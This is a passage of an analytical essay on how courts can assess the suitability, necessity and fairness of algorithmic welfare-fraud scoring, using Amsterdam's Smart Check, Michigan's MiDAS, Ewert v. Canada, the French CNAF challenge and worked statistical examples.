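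If the agency had used those 500 checks on high-scoring households, it would have found at most about 90 overpayments, so checking a random group instead means missing up to 75 a year. The random households also undergo an intrusive check that nothing in their files justified. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study of American tax audits, warns that poorly allocated random audits could burden taxpayers unnecessarily. It also found that even a 10% random sample can cut the bias in estimates for the whole population by a factor of more than 2.5. A small random group therefore seems easy to defend, especially if the agency starts with a light check of the paperwork.

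Some benefit authorities already do this. Sweden's social insurance agency investigated 6,129 people who had claimed an allowance for parents of sick children in 2017. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, the agency chose 1,047 of them at random and 5,082 by machine learning. The design was sound, but the recorded outcome was whether investigators found any mistake, so the data could not show how well the model found fraud. The agency refused to release the dataset, and the journalists then obtained it from the agency's supervisory body.

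Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag risky requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports that in 2024/25 the model was around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a randomised control group, judged by staff decisions. This is the right kind of evidence for suitability, but "three times as effective" could mean 3% against 1%, or 60% against 20%. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* put the returns at about £1.6 million a year at most, and DWP did not clarify whether they exceeded the cost of the tool.

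### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, on live applications and dropped it when the results were poor. The city had designed it to replace the caseworker who decides which new benefit applications deserve investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and to reject a higher share of those it investigated. A court could test whether the model met that aim.

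The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of algorithm that lets people see how it calculates a score. It used 15 inputs, including assets and previous benefits, and sent applications for investigation if they scored above 0.56. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

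In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and the share of those flagged who deserved investigation barely changed. The model also made more mistakes about some groups than others. The city ended the pilot that November, having spent an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

The training data probably explain part of the failure. Past investigators had labelled more than half of the training cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the real population. A model trained on the first group will greatly overestimate how many problems there are in the second. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. If so, the pilot was a fair test of the system as the city ran it, but not of how well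 the model could rank applicants. The label was also a weakness, since the city admitted that it was open to subjective interpretation.

The pilot was also small. At the caseworkers' rate of 7%, 1,600 applications would lead to about 110 investigations. If half of those found something, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. The published accounts differ on what the model was compared with. In the Pulitzer Center's account, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports describes the model as fully replacing the old process, which would leave only earlier periods for comparison. A court would want to establish which account is correct before relying on the result.

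Even so, the pilot revealed something about the model's suitability that transparency had not. The city had published the project in a register and given journalists several versions of the model. Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the register entry, still claims that the model can judge applications "better than a staff member" and that this makes checks more proportionate. The entry was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot ended. A judge who relied on it would reach the wrong conclusion about suitability.

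### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties, and learned how often it was wrong only after accusing tens of thousands of people. Government Technology reports that MiDAS worked without human backup between October 2013 and August 2015, on cases dating back as far as 2007. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a first, partial review had found the system wrong 93% of the time.

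The complete review produced a lower figure, but it was still very high. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that the agency re-examined 62,784 fraud findings. The computer had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those. It reversed 44% of the other 22,589, which the computer had started and an investigator had then worked on. Altogether, the agency withdrew about 44,000 findings, or 70%, and began refunding more than $20.8 million.

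The difference between 85% and 44% may not be due to the investigators, since the cases that reached them may have been stronger to begin with. Human involvement was also a weak safeguard, because 44% of the accusations were still wrong. The review was limited too, because the agency was judging its own work and left out 4,955 cases that people had already resolved on appeal. It also looked only at people it had accused, so the results are very informative about precision but can't be used to measure recall.

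In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. Part of the problem was therefore that MiDAS was much better at finding overpayments than fraud, but the agency had imposed penalties for fraud.

Another part was a rule that averaged the quarterly pay reported by employers across the weeks of the quarter. Suppose a woman earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits. Averaging makes her appear to have earned $600 every week, including the weeks she reported having no work. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment insurance agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) linked 72% of reversals to averaged wages in an interim count of cases with some staff involvement. That is hard to reconcile with the agency's later emphasis on intent,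 though the two announcements cover different sets of cases.

An explanation of the logic would have helped here, because anyone who read the averaging rule could have predicted false accusations, but only the case review could show how many there were. If an authority has never kept a random comparison group, a practical substitute is to have an independent reviewer check a random sample of a few hundred past decisions. The agency settled a federal lawsuit over computer-decided fraud cases in February 2017, so the suit produced no ruling on how accurate such a system must be.

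### Ewert and the untested tools

Canada's Supreme Court had to decide what follows when an authority has not tested its tools on the people it uses them on. Jeffrey Ewert, who identifies as Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, had spent more than 30 years in federal custody. The prison service used five tools to assess psychopathy or the risk of reoffending. The tools' developers had built and tested them on mostly non-Indigenous people. The scores were a factor in decisions about Ewert's security classification, temporary absences and parole.

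The evidence in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) was inconclusive. Mr Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, thought it more likely than not that the tools worked differently to some degree for Indigenous prisoners, but he could not say whether the difference was subtle and tolerable or profound and intolerable. The prison service had known of the concern since 2000 but had not researched these tools, although such research was feasible. It had studied certain other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners.

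Mr Ewert won his claim under section 24(1) of the Corrections and Conditional Release Act, which obliges the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that information about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The majority held that he had to prove only that the service had failed to take those steps, not that the tools were inaccurate (paragraph 47). The government argued that the tools were valuable because they were objective and reduced bias in clinicians' judgments. The majority replied that if the tools are useful because they are scientifically validated, that is all the more reason to require validation (41). Two judges dissented on the statutory claim because they thought the section required only accurate records of the scores.

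Both of his constitutional claims failed. Section 7 of the Charter protects life, liberty and security of the person. To show that the practice was arbitrary or overbroad under that section, he had to prove that it had no rational connection to the government's aim, and uncertainty about the tools' accuracy was not enough (73). His equality claim under section 15 failed because the evidence showed a risk that the tools were less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but not that they overestimated the danger those prisoners posed (79).

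The same lack of research therefore helped him on one claim and hurt him on the others, because they required him to prove different things. He had not established a breach of section 7 or 15, so the Court never reached section 1, where the government would have had to justify its actions. Someone who can easily show an interference, such as a family whose bank statements the state has read, is in a better position, because the missing test should then count against the state.

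The remedy was modest. To keep using the tools, the service had at least to research whether and how far they varied across cultures (67). The declaration did not overturn any decision about Mr Ewert (88), who had first complained 18 years earlier. In a plain-language summary, *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), court staff put the result more strongly, writing that prison authorities must show that the tools are effective for Indigenous inmates. The judgment itself requires research, and the next step depends on the findings.

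### How much effectiveness courts require

Courts have required very little at the suitability step. The Hague court found SyRI "not unsuitable" without any results, and the CJEU accepted the passenger-data system despite its high error rate. In *Ewert*, the majority said that a practice can be unsound, or less effective than an alternative, without being arbitrary. Smart Check would probably pass such a test, because it presumably did better than random selection. The test does not protect many people, since even MiDAS could pass it on the basis of the roughly 6,000 computer-decided fraud findings that survived the review.

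*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) argues that the SyRI ruling reveals little about automated fraud detection in general because it is limited to the circumstances of the case. Later courts can therefore ask for more than the SyRI court did, at least once a system has run long enough to have results.

In *Ewert*, the prison service had a credible reason to doubt its tools and a feasible way to test them, but did nothing for years. A court could treat such a failure to test as a failure to prove suitability, although the statutory ruling in *Ewert* rested on the wording of one Canadian statute. Before launch, the authority would need to test the model on past cases and plan how to measure outcomes, preferably with a random comparison group. After a year or two, it would need to show the court the measured outcomes.

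Demonstrated benefit matters most at the balancing step, where, under Lord Reed's formulation in *Bank Mellat*, the court counts the importance of the aim only to the extent that the measure will achieve it. The benefits agency can cite 750 additional overpayments, the difference between 900 and 150. Amsterdam would have had far less benefit to cite, because Smart Check's hit rate was about the same as the caseworkers'. Any extra cases it found came from investigating more people, which the caseworkers could have done without it.

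## Comparing the model with less intrusive alternatives

Amsterdam's caseworkers were an alternative to Smart Check, and the pilot happened to compare the two. Courts need comparisons like this at the necessity step, and an explanation of the model is little help in making them. A court may learn that receiving a disability benefit adds three points to a household's score, but it still won't know how many overpayments the agency would have found without considering disability benefits. To find out, someone has to test the alternative and count the overpayments it finds.

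### Running the comparison

The agency should define its aim and how it will measure success before it sees any results. In the running example, the aim is to recover or prevent substantial overpayments, and the main measure is how many overpaid households the agency finds in a year's 5,000 checks. The wording of the aim can decide the case. If the agency defined the aim as finding as many overpayments as a risk model can, no alternative would qualify. If it left out prevention, it would rule out helping people fill in their claims correctly as an alternative.

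Comparing the model with alternatives also requires deciding what counts as intrusive. A scheme can burden people through the data it uses, the number of households it scores, the number it checks and what happens during a check, and reducing one burden may increase another. Random selection needs no profile of anyone, but it sends caseworkers to far more correctly paid families for each overpayment they find. Pre-filled claim forms may spare families a home visit, but they require collecting payroll data on everyone. Because these burdens have no common measure, the agency should report each one separately and let the judge weigh them.

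With invented results, the benefits agency's list might look like this.

| Measure | What changes for households | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | – | 900 overpayments found |
| Random checks | The agency profiles nobody | 150 found |
| One simple rule: declared income is lower than the employer reported | The agency uses two facts about each household | 520 found |
| Model without disability and household-type data | The agency uses less sensitive data | 860 found |
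| Simpler model with four inputs | The agency uses much less data | 790 found |
| Higher cut-off | The agency checks half as many households | 560 found in 2,500 checks |
| Help with claims | The agency scores nobody | 600 overpayments prevented |

The higher cut-off is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the model. With it, the agency would miss 340 of the overpayments it now finds, but would check 1,940 correctly paid families instead of 4,100.

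The agency should test the models and the simple rule on the same households. Its old case files aren't enough for this, because they rarely cover the households that only the alternative would have selected (the selective labels problem). One solution is to run both models side by side for a year and check every household that either of them selects. Help with claims needs a trial, since case files can't show whether a phone call would have prevented a mistake. The agency could offer help to 10,000 randomly chosen households and compare them with 10,000 others. If it then overpaid 2.4% of the first group and 3% of the second, a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. Across 100,000 households, it would amount to the 600 prevented overpayments in the table.

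The results also need a margin of error. The model without disability and household-type data finds 860 overpayments against 900. If these results came from separate samples of 5,000 households, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, would be

√(5,000 × 0.18 × 0.82 + 5,000 × 0.172 × 0.828) ≈ 38.

The gap of 40 is about one standard error, so the full model might really find 115 more overpayments than the reduced one, or 35 fewer. The data therefore do not show whether the agency needs the intrusive inputs.

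Testing both models on the same households gives a much more precise comparison. Suppose both models select 4,000 of the same households, 760 of which were overpaid. These count equally for both models, so the whole difference comes from the households that only one model selects. The 1,000 that only the full model selects contain 140 overpayments, and the 1,000 that only the reduced model selects contain 100. The gap is therefore 40 overpayments, and its standard error falls to about 15, so the true gap is probably between about 10 and 70. The full model is now very likely better, and the court has to decide whether so small an advantage makes the extra data necessary.

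### How much accuracy a court may ask an agency to give up

On a strict view, an agency doesn't have to accept any loss of effectiveness to make its model less intrusive. The CJEU held in *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (2021) that processing personal data is not necessary if the aim can reasonably be achieved "just as effectively" by less restrictive means. The applicants in a French case on benefit checks quote this passage in their application, which Amnesty International (2024) published in English. Taken literally, the phrase rules out a less intrusive model once the agency proves any loss of effectiveness, and the court can consider how small the loss is only at the balancing stage. One argument for this view is that judges who reject a more effective measure are deciding how much public money the state should forgo, which is normally a decision for elected politicians.

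Almost any extra data will improve a model slightly, so an agency could justify every data field it holds by pointing to the small gain from each. The Supreme Court of Canada addressed a similar difficulty in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), saying that an alternative need not achieve the aim to exactly the same degree, and that courts should not accept an aim defined so precisely that no other measure could meet it. In *Bank Mellat*, Lord Reed asked whether a less intrusive measure could have been used "without unacceptably compromising" the objective. Even the CJEU's wording allows some flexibility, because it includes "reasonably".

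The tolerant view is better for risk models, provided the agency fixes the tolerance before the test. Medical researchers do this when they test whether a gentler treatment is good enough. Suppose the agency decides it could accept losing 45 overpayments, or 5% of the total. The true gap lies between 10 and 70, so the agency has shown neither that the reduced model is good enough nor that it isn't. Since the state has to justify the interference, it should lose on this point. If the range had been 50 to 80, the agency would have shown that the reduced model was not good enough, and the court would move on to balancing.

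An agency can also make up for lost accuracy by using more staff to check more households. If one in ten of the next households on the reduced model's list was overpaid, 400 extra checks would find the missing 40. But caseworkers would also visit 360 families that had not been overpaid, and a judge might reasonably consider that worse than processing everyone's disability data.

### Many models with the same accuracy

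An agency that defends every input to its model has usually considered only that model. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that very different models often predict equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A Rashomon set contains every model of a chosen type that performs within a fixed tolerance of the best one. If the best model finds 900 overpayments and the tolerance is 2%, the set includes every model of that type that finds at least 882.

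Such a set can be large for two main reasons. First, inputs overlap, so a model can often replace one with another. For example, a family that has changed landlord three times has probably also changed address three times. Second, outcomes are partly unpredictable. Two families may have identical files, but one remembers to report a pay rise and the other forgets, and no model can tell them apart. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, argue that noisy data of this kind tend to produce large Rashomon sets, and that large sets often include models that are simpler or fairer than the one the developer chose, with no loss of accuracy.

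For some types of model, such as small decision trees, software can list the entire set. The agency could look for a tree that finds at least 882 overpayments without using disability data. If there is one, the agency will struggle to argue that it needs those data. If every tree in the set uses them, the agency has good evidence that they matter for small decision trees trained on its files, though a different type of model might not need them.

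The general argument from the Rashomon effect can't settle a particular case, because the number of models with similar accuracy depends on the agency's own data. A claimant who cites the effect gives the court a good reason to ask whether the agency looked for alternatives, but has not yet identified one.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is another model or procedure that serves the same aim about as well with smaller differences between groups. The idea comes from American discrimination law, under which a practice that puts one group at a disadvantage can be unlawful if such an alternative was available. Developers search for one by training many variants of the current model. They may drop or recombine inputs, or penalise differences between groups during training. They then keep any that are accurate enough and have a smaller gap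 between groups.

A search can easily make a worse variant look better than the current model. Suppose the agency tests 200 variants, each of which would really find 860 overpayments, and the chance errors in the tests are independent. The luckiest variant will appear to find about 930, more than the current model. In practice the variants would select many of the same households, so the effect would be smaller, but the agency should still retest the winner on households not used to choose it. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2025) argues that a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm fails without fresh test data, and that courts therefore also need a standard of reasonableness.

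They also identify limits on what a search can achieve. One is mathematical, because the size of each group and its rate of overpayment restrict the possible combinations of accuracy and equality. Suppose lone parents make up 20,000 of the agency's households, and it has overpaid 1,200 of them and 1,800 of the other 80,000. If the agency had to check 5% of each group, it could check only 1,000 lone parents. Even a perfect model would miss 200 overpaid lone parents and find 2,800 of the 3,000 overpaid households. But the agency's actual model finds only 900, so this limit leaves plenty of room for a model that is both more accurate and more equal.

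Another limit is that finding the model with the smallest gap at a given level of accuracy is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every such problem quickly. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas still consider these limits weak, and offer evidence that developers can often find improvements without solving the problem perfectly.

A failed search is weak evidence that no less intrusive alternative exists. The developers may have tried only one type of model, stopped after a week, or used a test set too small to recognise a good candidate. They can sometimes prove more when the question is narrow. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) describes a method for linear models, which add up weighted inputs. The method either finds a less discriminatory model or certifies that none exists. The certificate covers only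 that type of model on that dataset, so it cannot rule out a less discriminatory neural network, let alone an alternative such as a better claim form.

A court should ask for a record of the search for less intrusive models, showing what the developers tried, how long they spent, which accuracy requirement they set and which candidates they rejected. An agency that can produce this record has a reasonable defence, but one that trained only a single model has no evidence about whether a less intrusive model would have been accurate enough.

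### The case against CNAF

The most detailed legal dispute about alternatives to a benefits model is in France. CNAF, the national family benefits fund, oversees local offices that pay 13.8 million households. Every month, it scores each household between 0 and 1 for the risk that it has been overpaid. Local offices receive lists of the highest-scoring households and can check their documents or visit them at home. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, an inspector on a home visit can look at any document and question the neighbours, and may even count the toothbrushes in the bathroom.

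La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, and 14 other organisations asked CNAF to abandon the scores. CNAF did not reply, which counts as a refusal under French law. In October 2024, the organisations asked the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, to annul that refusal (case no. 498440). They argue that the system is disproportionate and discriminatory, and that it breaks the EU's restrictions on fully automated decisions.

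The applicants base their disproportion claim first on the amount of data CNAF uses. The version of the model in use at the time, built in 2018, had 41 variables, some of which combine many facts. For instance, CNAF needs 24 facts to count the months in which a claimant and their partner worked during the past year. It also uses data on partners and children, so the system covers about 32 million people, nearly half of the French population. The applicants say that this violates the essence of the right to privacy, or is at least unnecessary because CNAF could find overpayments by other means.

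To avoid the rules on automated decisions, CNAF argues that the score does not significantly affect people, because an inspector decides whether to open a check. In La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief of January 2026, the applicants reply that a score with no significant effect on who gets checked could not be necessary. This is a good argument, and it applies to any agency that plays down its model's influence.

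### What the statistics on checks show

CNAF had defended the model as effective because checks triggered by its score made up 6% of all document and on-site checks but found almost 25% of the overpayments. The applicants object that this combines two very different types of check. Home visits are more thorough and find much more money than document checks, and the score triggers a large share of them. The application gives CNAF's statistics for each type. The averages per check below are calculated from those statistics, as is the estimate of 43%, which assumes that the score triggered the same share of visits in 2019 as in 2021.

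| Type of check | Number (2021) | Overpayments found (2021) | Average per check | Share that found an overpayment (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On site, triggered by score | 88,196 | €144 million | €1,630 | 60% |
| On site, other | 39,682 | €146 million | €3,680 | About 43% |
| Documents, triggered by score | 165,962 | €76 million | €460 | 26% |
| Documents, other | About 3.7 million | About €369 million | About €100 | 47% for the annual income check |

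The applicants are right about the headline figure. The checks triggered by the score found about €220 million, and they would have found about €219 million if they had found only the average amount for their type. The apparent advantage arises almost entirely because about a third of these checks were home visits, compared with about 1% of the others.

The applicants' comparison is selective, however. For home visits, they emphasise the money found, and other visits find more than twice as much as those prompted by the score. For document checks, they emphasise the share that found an overpayment, which is 47% for the annual check on declared income and 26% for the score. The score looks much better if the measures are swapped. Its home visits find an overpayment more often than other visits, and its document checks find, on average, over four times as much money as other document checks.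 An agency therefore needs to choose its measure before anyone sees the results.

A more serious weakness is that the two methods dealt with different households. According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), its offices also open checks when they notice an inconsistency or receive a report from another body. Inspectors would be expected to find a lot of money in these cases, because somebody has already pointed to a problem. But there may not be another 88,000 households with such an obvious problem, so CNAF might not be able to replace the score with more checks of this kind. The statistics raise a real doubt about the model but do not show that an alternative would do as well.

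CNAF is unusually well placed to resolve that doubt because it also checks 6,000 randomly chosen files every year. In the 2022 and 2023 samples, 18% of households had the kind of overpayment the model looks for (at least €600 over at least six months). If CNAF reported the same percentage for high-scoring households and for those selected by a simple rule, the Council of State could compare the score with both random selection and the simple rule.

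### The model CNAF replaced it with

In January 2026, while the case was pending, CNAF introduced a new version trained on 12,000 of those random files. It combines two models, one for periods before France began to pre-fill claimants' income declarations and one for periods after. *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (CNAF, 2026) lists 17 variables for one model and 11 for the other. CNAF left out gender, nationality, address, claimants' contacts with its offices, and earlier checks or disputes. It was willing to use disability benefits, reasoning that the benefit rules could justify it, but its statistical selection process dropped them because they added too little.

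The new version therefore resembles the reduced model in the running example, except that it did better than its predecessor. CNAF's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025), the minutes of its ethics committee for October, records that in tests the 17-variable model outperformed the 2018 version on both the share of files with a large overpayment and the average amount. The minutes give no figures, but the result suggests that much of the older model's data was unnecessary. CNAF can fairly reply that the 2018 model was trained on files from 2015 to 2017 and that the benefit rules had changed since. To separate the two explanations, it would have to retrain a model with all 41 variables on the new files and compare it with the smaller one.

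CNAF published the new version's code and weights on 15 January 2026. Five days later, in a brief to the court, it still defended keeping its current code secret. The weights are odds ratios, which multiply the odds of a large overpayment. In one of the two models, an in-work benefit averaging more than €250 a month has an odds ratio of 2.7, which would raise a 20% risk to about 40%. The applicants use such weights to argue that the system discriminates directly against people in a vulnerable economic situation. The weights are less useful for assessing necessity, because an outsider can calculate scores with them but can't train and test a rival model without the 12,000 files, which CNAF holds.

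The publication also did not cover the version in use when CNAF refused to abandon the system, which the applicants had requested separately. CNAF's *Modèle DMDE 2018* now lists that version's variables and weights. The model included family type as a separate variable and gave lone parents an odds ratio of 1.7 compared with couples with children.

The new version has no such variable, but lone parents' share of the highest-scoring 5% of households has barely changed. It was 43% under the 2018 model, and CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025) gives 43% for the new model before pre-filling and 40% after. Other variables, such as benefit amounts, presumably carry much of the same information. Removing a sensitive input can make a model less intrusive without making it less discriminatory, so an agency has to test for intrusiveness and discrimination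 separately.

These percentages come from an internal study of the top 5% of scores, which the applicants obtained and filed in December 2025. The study also found that households with low incomes or a non-EU national were over-represented. CNAF, whose own statisticians produced the study, told the court that it was not reliable or significant evidence of discrimination. The applicants answer that the study covered all claimants in 2024, and that since the score triggers checks on only about 2% of households, the top 5% must include nearly everyone checked because of their score. Their answer is persuasive on coverage, but because inspectors work down the list from the top, the figures for the top 5% may understate the imbalance among people actually checked. Under the 2018 model, lone parents made up 49% of the top 1%.

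The study examined one real alternative, selecting the 5% of households with the highest benefit payments. But it compared which households each method would select, not how many overpayments each would find, so it can't show whether the model is necessary.

### The alternatives CNAF did not test

Members of CNAF's ethics committee raised several of the missing comparisons themselves. The November working group noted that the Council of Europe had been urging authorities since 2017 to give up such models, which would mean either selecting people at random or justifying the targeting very rigorously. It expected CNAF to find a debate on random checks hard to avoid. On economic criteria, according to the group's minutes, random selection is the only alternative and would mean giving up targeting altogether.

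CNAF could make the model less intrusive by keeping only some economic variables, raising the cut-off, or looking only for larger overpayments. The working group discussed a threshold of €1,000 instead of €600, but according to the minutes, measuring its effects would require building a complete new model, which would be disproportionate work. A court might accept this reason for not testing a tenth variant, but it is harder to accept for the first, since CNAF had just built two models and its scores cover half the country.

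At the October meeting, committee members also suggested comparing targeted checks with a campaign to prevent overpayments. CNAF replied that it was analysing the causes of overpayments. Claimants across France had already been receiving pre-filled income declarations since March 2025, and CNAF expects this to reduce overpayments considerably. It plans to use some of the staff time saved for more checks based on the score. However, if pre-filling removes most of the mistakes, scoring everyone will bring less benefit, and CNAF will need new results to justify it.

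In its January brief, as quoted by the applicants, CNAF argued that choosing households at random or by benefit amount would only put different pressure on certain groups. This is true, but it is a reason for CNAF to compare the burdens.

### Who has to prove necessity

Because so many comparisons are missing, the case may depend on the burden of proof. The applicants say that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, CNAF must prove that its system is effective and uses no more data than it needs. Their brief cites Article 6(2), although the rule that an organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance is in Article 5(2). The argument is still sound, and it fits the general principle that the state must justify its interference.

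Under a separate French rule for discrimination, a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that objective reasons justify the measure. CNAF contends that this rule applies only when identified victims bring the case, and here the applicants are organisations. The applicants reply that the CJEU has let associations rely on the rule without representing a particular victim, for example in *Feryn* (2008), and that CNAF has confused the right to bring a case with the burden of proof. The applicants' argument seems stronger. The November minutes also state that CNAF must demonstrate that its models do not discriminate, although a note of a working group's discussion doesn't bind CNAF in court.

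The Defender of Rights, France's independent equality and rights ombudsman, sided with the applicants on the evidence. In its October 2025 observations to the court, it concluded that CNAF had not provided enough information to show that checking certain protected groups more often was a necessary and appropriate way to manage public money and fight fraud.

The Council of State does not appear to have ruled yet. Solidaires (2026), a trade union federation that supports the challenge, reported that the written phase would close at the end of January and that the coalition expected a hearing in the spring. The judges may have to assess two models. The applicants' main claim concerns the refusal in September 2024, when the 2018 version was in use. If that claim fails, they have asked the court to find the system unlawful from January 2026 because of the new model. In La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's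 discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the coalition also called for a referral to the CJEU. The applicants' proposed questions include whether scoring nearly half the population on such detailed data is manifestly disproportionate. An answer could clarify how much accuracy an agency may have to give up under the words "just as effectively".

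## Measuring who bears the errors

Lone parents headed about 40% of the highest-scoring households in CNAF's internal study. Nobody counted how many of those parents owed nothing, so the study cannot show how many families CNAF would check needlessly. A court needs that number at the balancing step. It also needs to know what a wrongful check involves, how long it lasts and whether some groups bear more than their share.

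### Three measures and three complaints

Suppose the benefits agency's random checks show that it overpaid 500 of its 20,000 lone-parent households and 2,500 of the other 80,000, instead of the 1,200 and 1,800 assumed earlier. The model still selects 5,000 households and finds 900 overpayments.

| | Lone parents | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Overpaid | 500 (2.5%) | 2,500 (3.1%) |
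| Selected | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Rightly selected | 300 | 600 |
| Wrongly selected | 1,700 | 2,400 |
| False-flag rate | 8.7% | 3.1% |
| Precision | 15% | 20% |
| Recall | 60% | 24% |

A correctly paid lone parent would point to the false-flag rate, because she was almost three times as likely to face a needless check as a correctly paid household of another type. The false-flag rate is the most useful of the three measures for balancing, because it describes the burden on people who gave the agency no reason to act. It also matters for indirect discrimination, where a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.

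A court can use precision to judge how good the agency's grounds were for its selections. The agency was right about 15% of the lone parents it selected and 20% of the others, so on average it acted against lone parents on weaker evidence. That resembles the Treasury's failure in *Bank Mellat* to justify singling out one bank. But a few hundred very obvious cases among the other households could raise that group's precision even if the agency applied the same standard to everyone at the cut-off. The agency should therefore also report precision for households just above the cut-off.

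Recall is relevant to whether the agency enforces its rules evenly. An overpaid lone parent can complain that the agency finds 60% of overpaid lone parents but only 24% of other overpaid households. A court may have little sympathy, since she does owe the money. The complaint would be much stronger if the model were used to find families the agency had underpaid, because the group with low recall would then miss out on money it was owed.

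Lone parents are only 20% of all households but 41% of those wrongly selected. The agency's lawyer can use the same table to say, accurately, that 59% of the wrongly selected households were not lone parents.

### Why the measures conflict

A claimant might reasonably ask the agency to make all three measures equal across the groups. The agency generally cannot do this if it overpays one group more often than another. For a group in which the agency has overpaid a share *p*,

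false-flag rate = recall × ((1 − precision) / precision) × (*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The formula is just a way of counting people. The model rightly selects 300 lone parents. At a precision of 15%, it wrongly selects 85 for every 15 it rightly selects, or 1,700 in total. Dividing 1,700 by the 19,500 correctly paid lone parents gives a false-flag rate of 8.7%. If two groups have the same recall and precision but a different *p*, their false-flag rates must differ, except in the unlikely case that the model never selects anyone wrongly or never finds anyone.

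Suppose that, in the earlier example, the agency had overpaid 1,200 lone parents and 1,800 other households. The model again selected 2,000 lone parents, 360 of them correctly, and 3,000 other households, 540 of them correctly. Precision would be 18% and recall 30% in both groups. The false-flag rates would still be 8.7% for lone parents and 3.1% for other households, the same as in the table. A judge who saw only those two rates could not tell whether the model exaggerates lone parents' risk or is equally precise for both groups.

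Agencies can therefore fairly argue that some inequality was mathematically unavoidable, but the court should check whether this explains the inequality in front of it. It does if the agency overpaid 1,200 lone parents. If it overpaid 500, precision of 18% and recall of 30% for both groups would produce false-flag rates of 3.5% for lone parents and 4.4% for everyone else. The agency could not then use the different rates of overpayment to justify a higher false-flag rate for lone parents.

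To decide which situation it is in, the agency has to know how often it overpays each group, and it can learn that reliably only from random checks. The 500 random checks suggested earlier would include about 100 lone parents. The agency would expect to find two or three overpayments among them in one version of the example and six in the other, a difference too small to rely on. If it checked 1,000 randomly chosen lone parents, it would expect about 25 or about 60 overpayments and could tell the two versions apart. But it would then be checking another 5% of the group that the test is supposed to protect.

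The agency still has a choice when the conflict is unavoidable. It could equalize the false-flag rates by setting a higher cut-off for lone parents. But it would then find fewer of their overpayments and would treat families differently because of their type, which may be unlawful. A court can hardly require all three kinds of equality, but it can ask which one the agency chose and why. When Amsterdam decided to stop Smart Check, it at least knew that the system made more mistakes about some groups.

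### How bad and how long

Error rates count a letter and a suspended payment equally. Suppose that, of the 4,100 households the agency wrongly selected, 3,000 received a request for documents and were told within two weeks that nothing was wrong, 900 had a home visit, and 200 lost their payments for an average of six weeks. If 120 of those 200 were lone parents, then lone parents bore 60% of the worst errors while making up 20% of the households. The false-flag rates don't show this. To measure it, the agency has to record what happened in each wrongful check and when it started and ended.

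It also matters whether the same families are checked repeatedly. If each year's selection were independent of the last, about 37% of correctly paid lone parents would undergo at least one needless check within five years. But family type and income sources change slowly, so the model may well pick the same families again. In the extreme case, 8.7% would face a needless check every year and the rest never would. The annual false-flag rate is the same in both cases. Many people would think the second pattern worse, and an agency could avoid much of it by not rechecking a family for a while after clearing it.

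### Bridges and the missing denominator

Balancing is much harder when figures like these are missing or no party disputes them, as two British cases on live facial recognition show. The claimant in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (Court of Appeal, 2020) was Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, who said that the police's cameras had captured his face twice. South Wales Police had used the technology about 50 times between 2017 and 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces.

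On a shopping street in December 2017, the software compared passers-by with more than 900 people on three watchlists. Of its ten possible matches, eight were correct and led to two arrests. The other two were wrong, and the police did not intervene in one of those cases. At a defence exhibition the following March, the software made one correct match and no false ones, and the police made no arrests.

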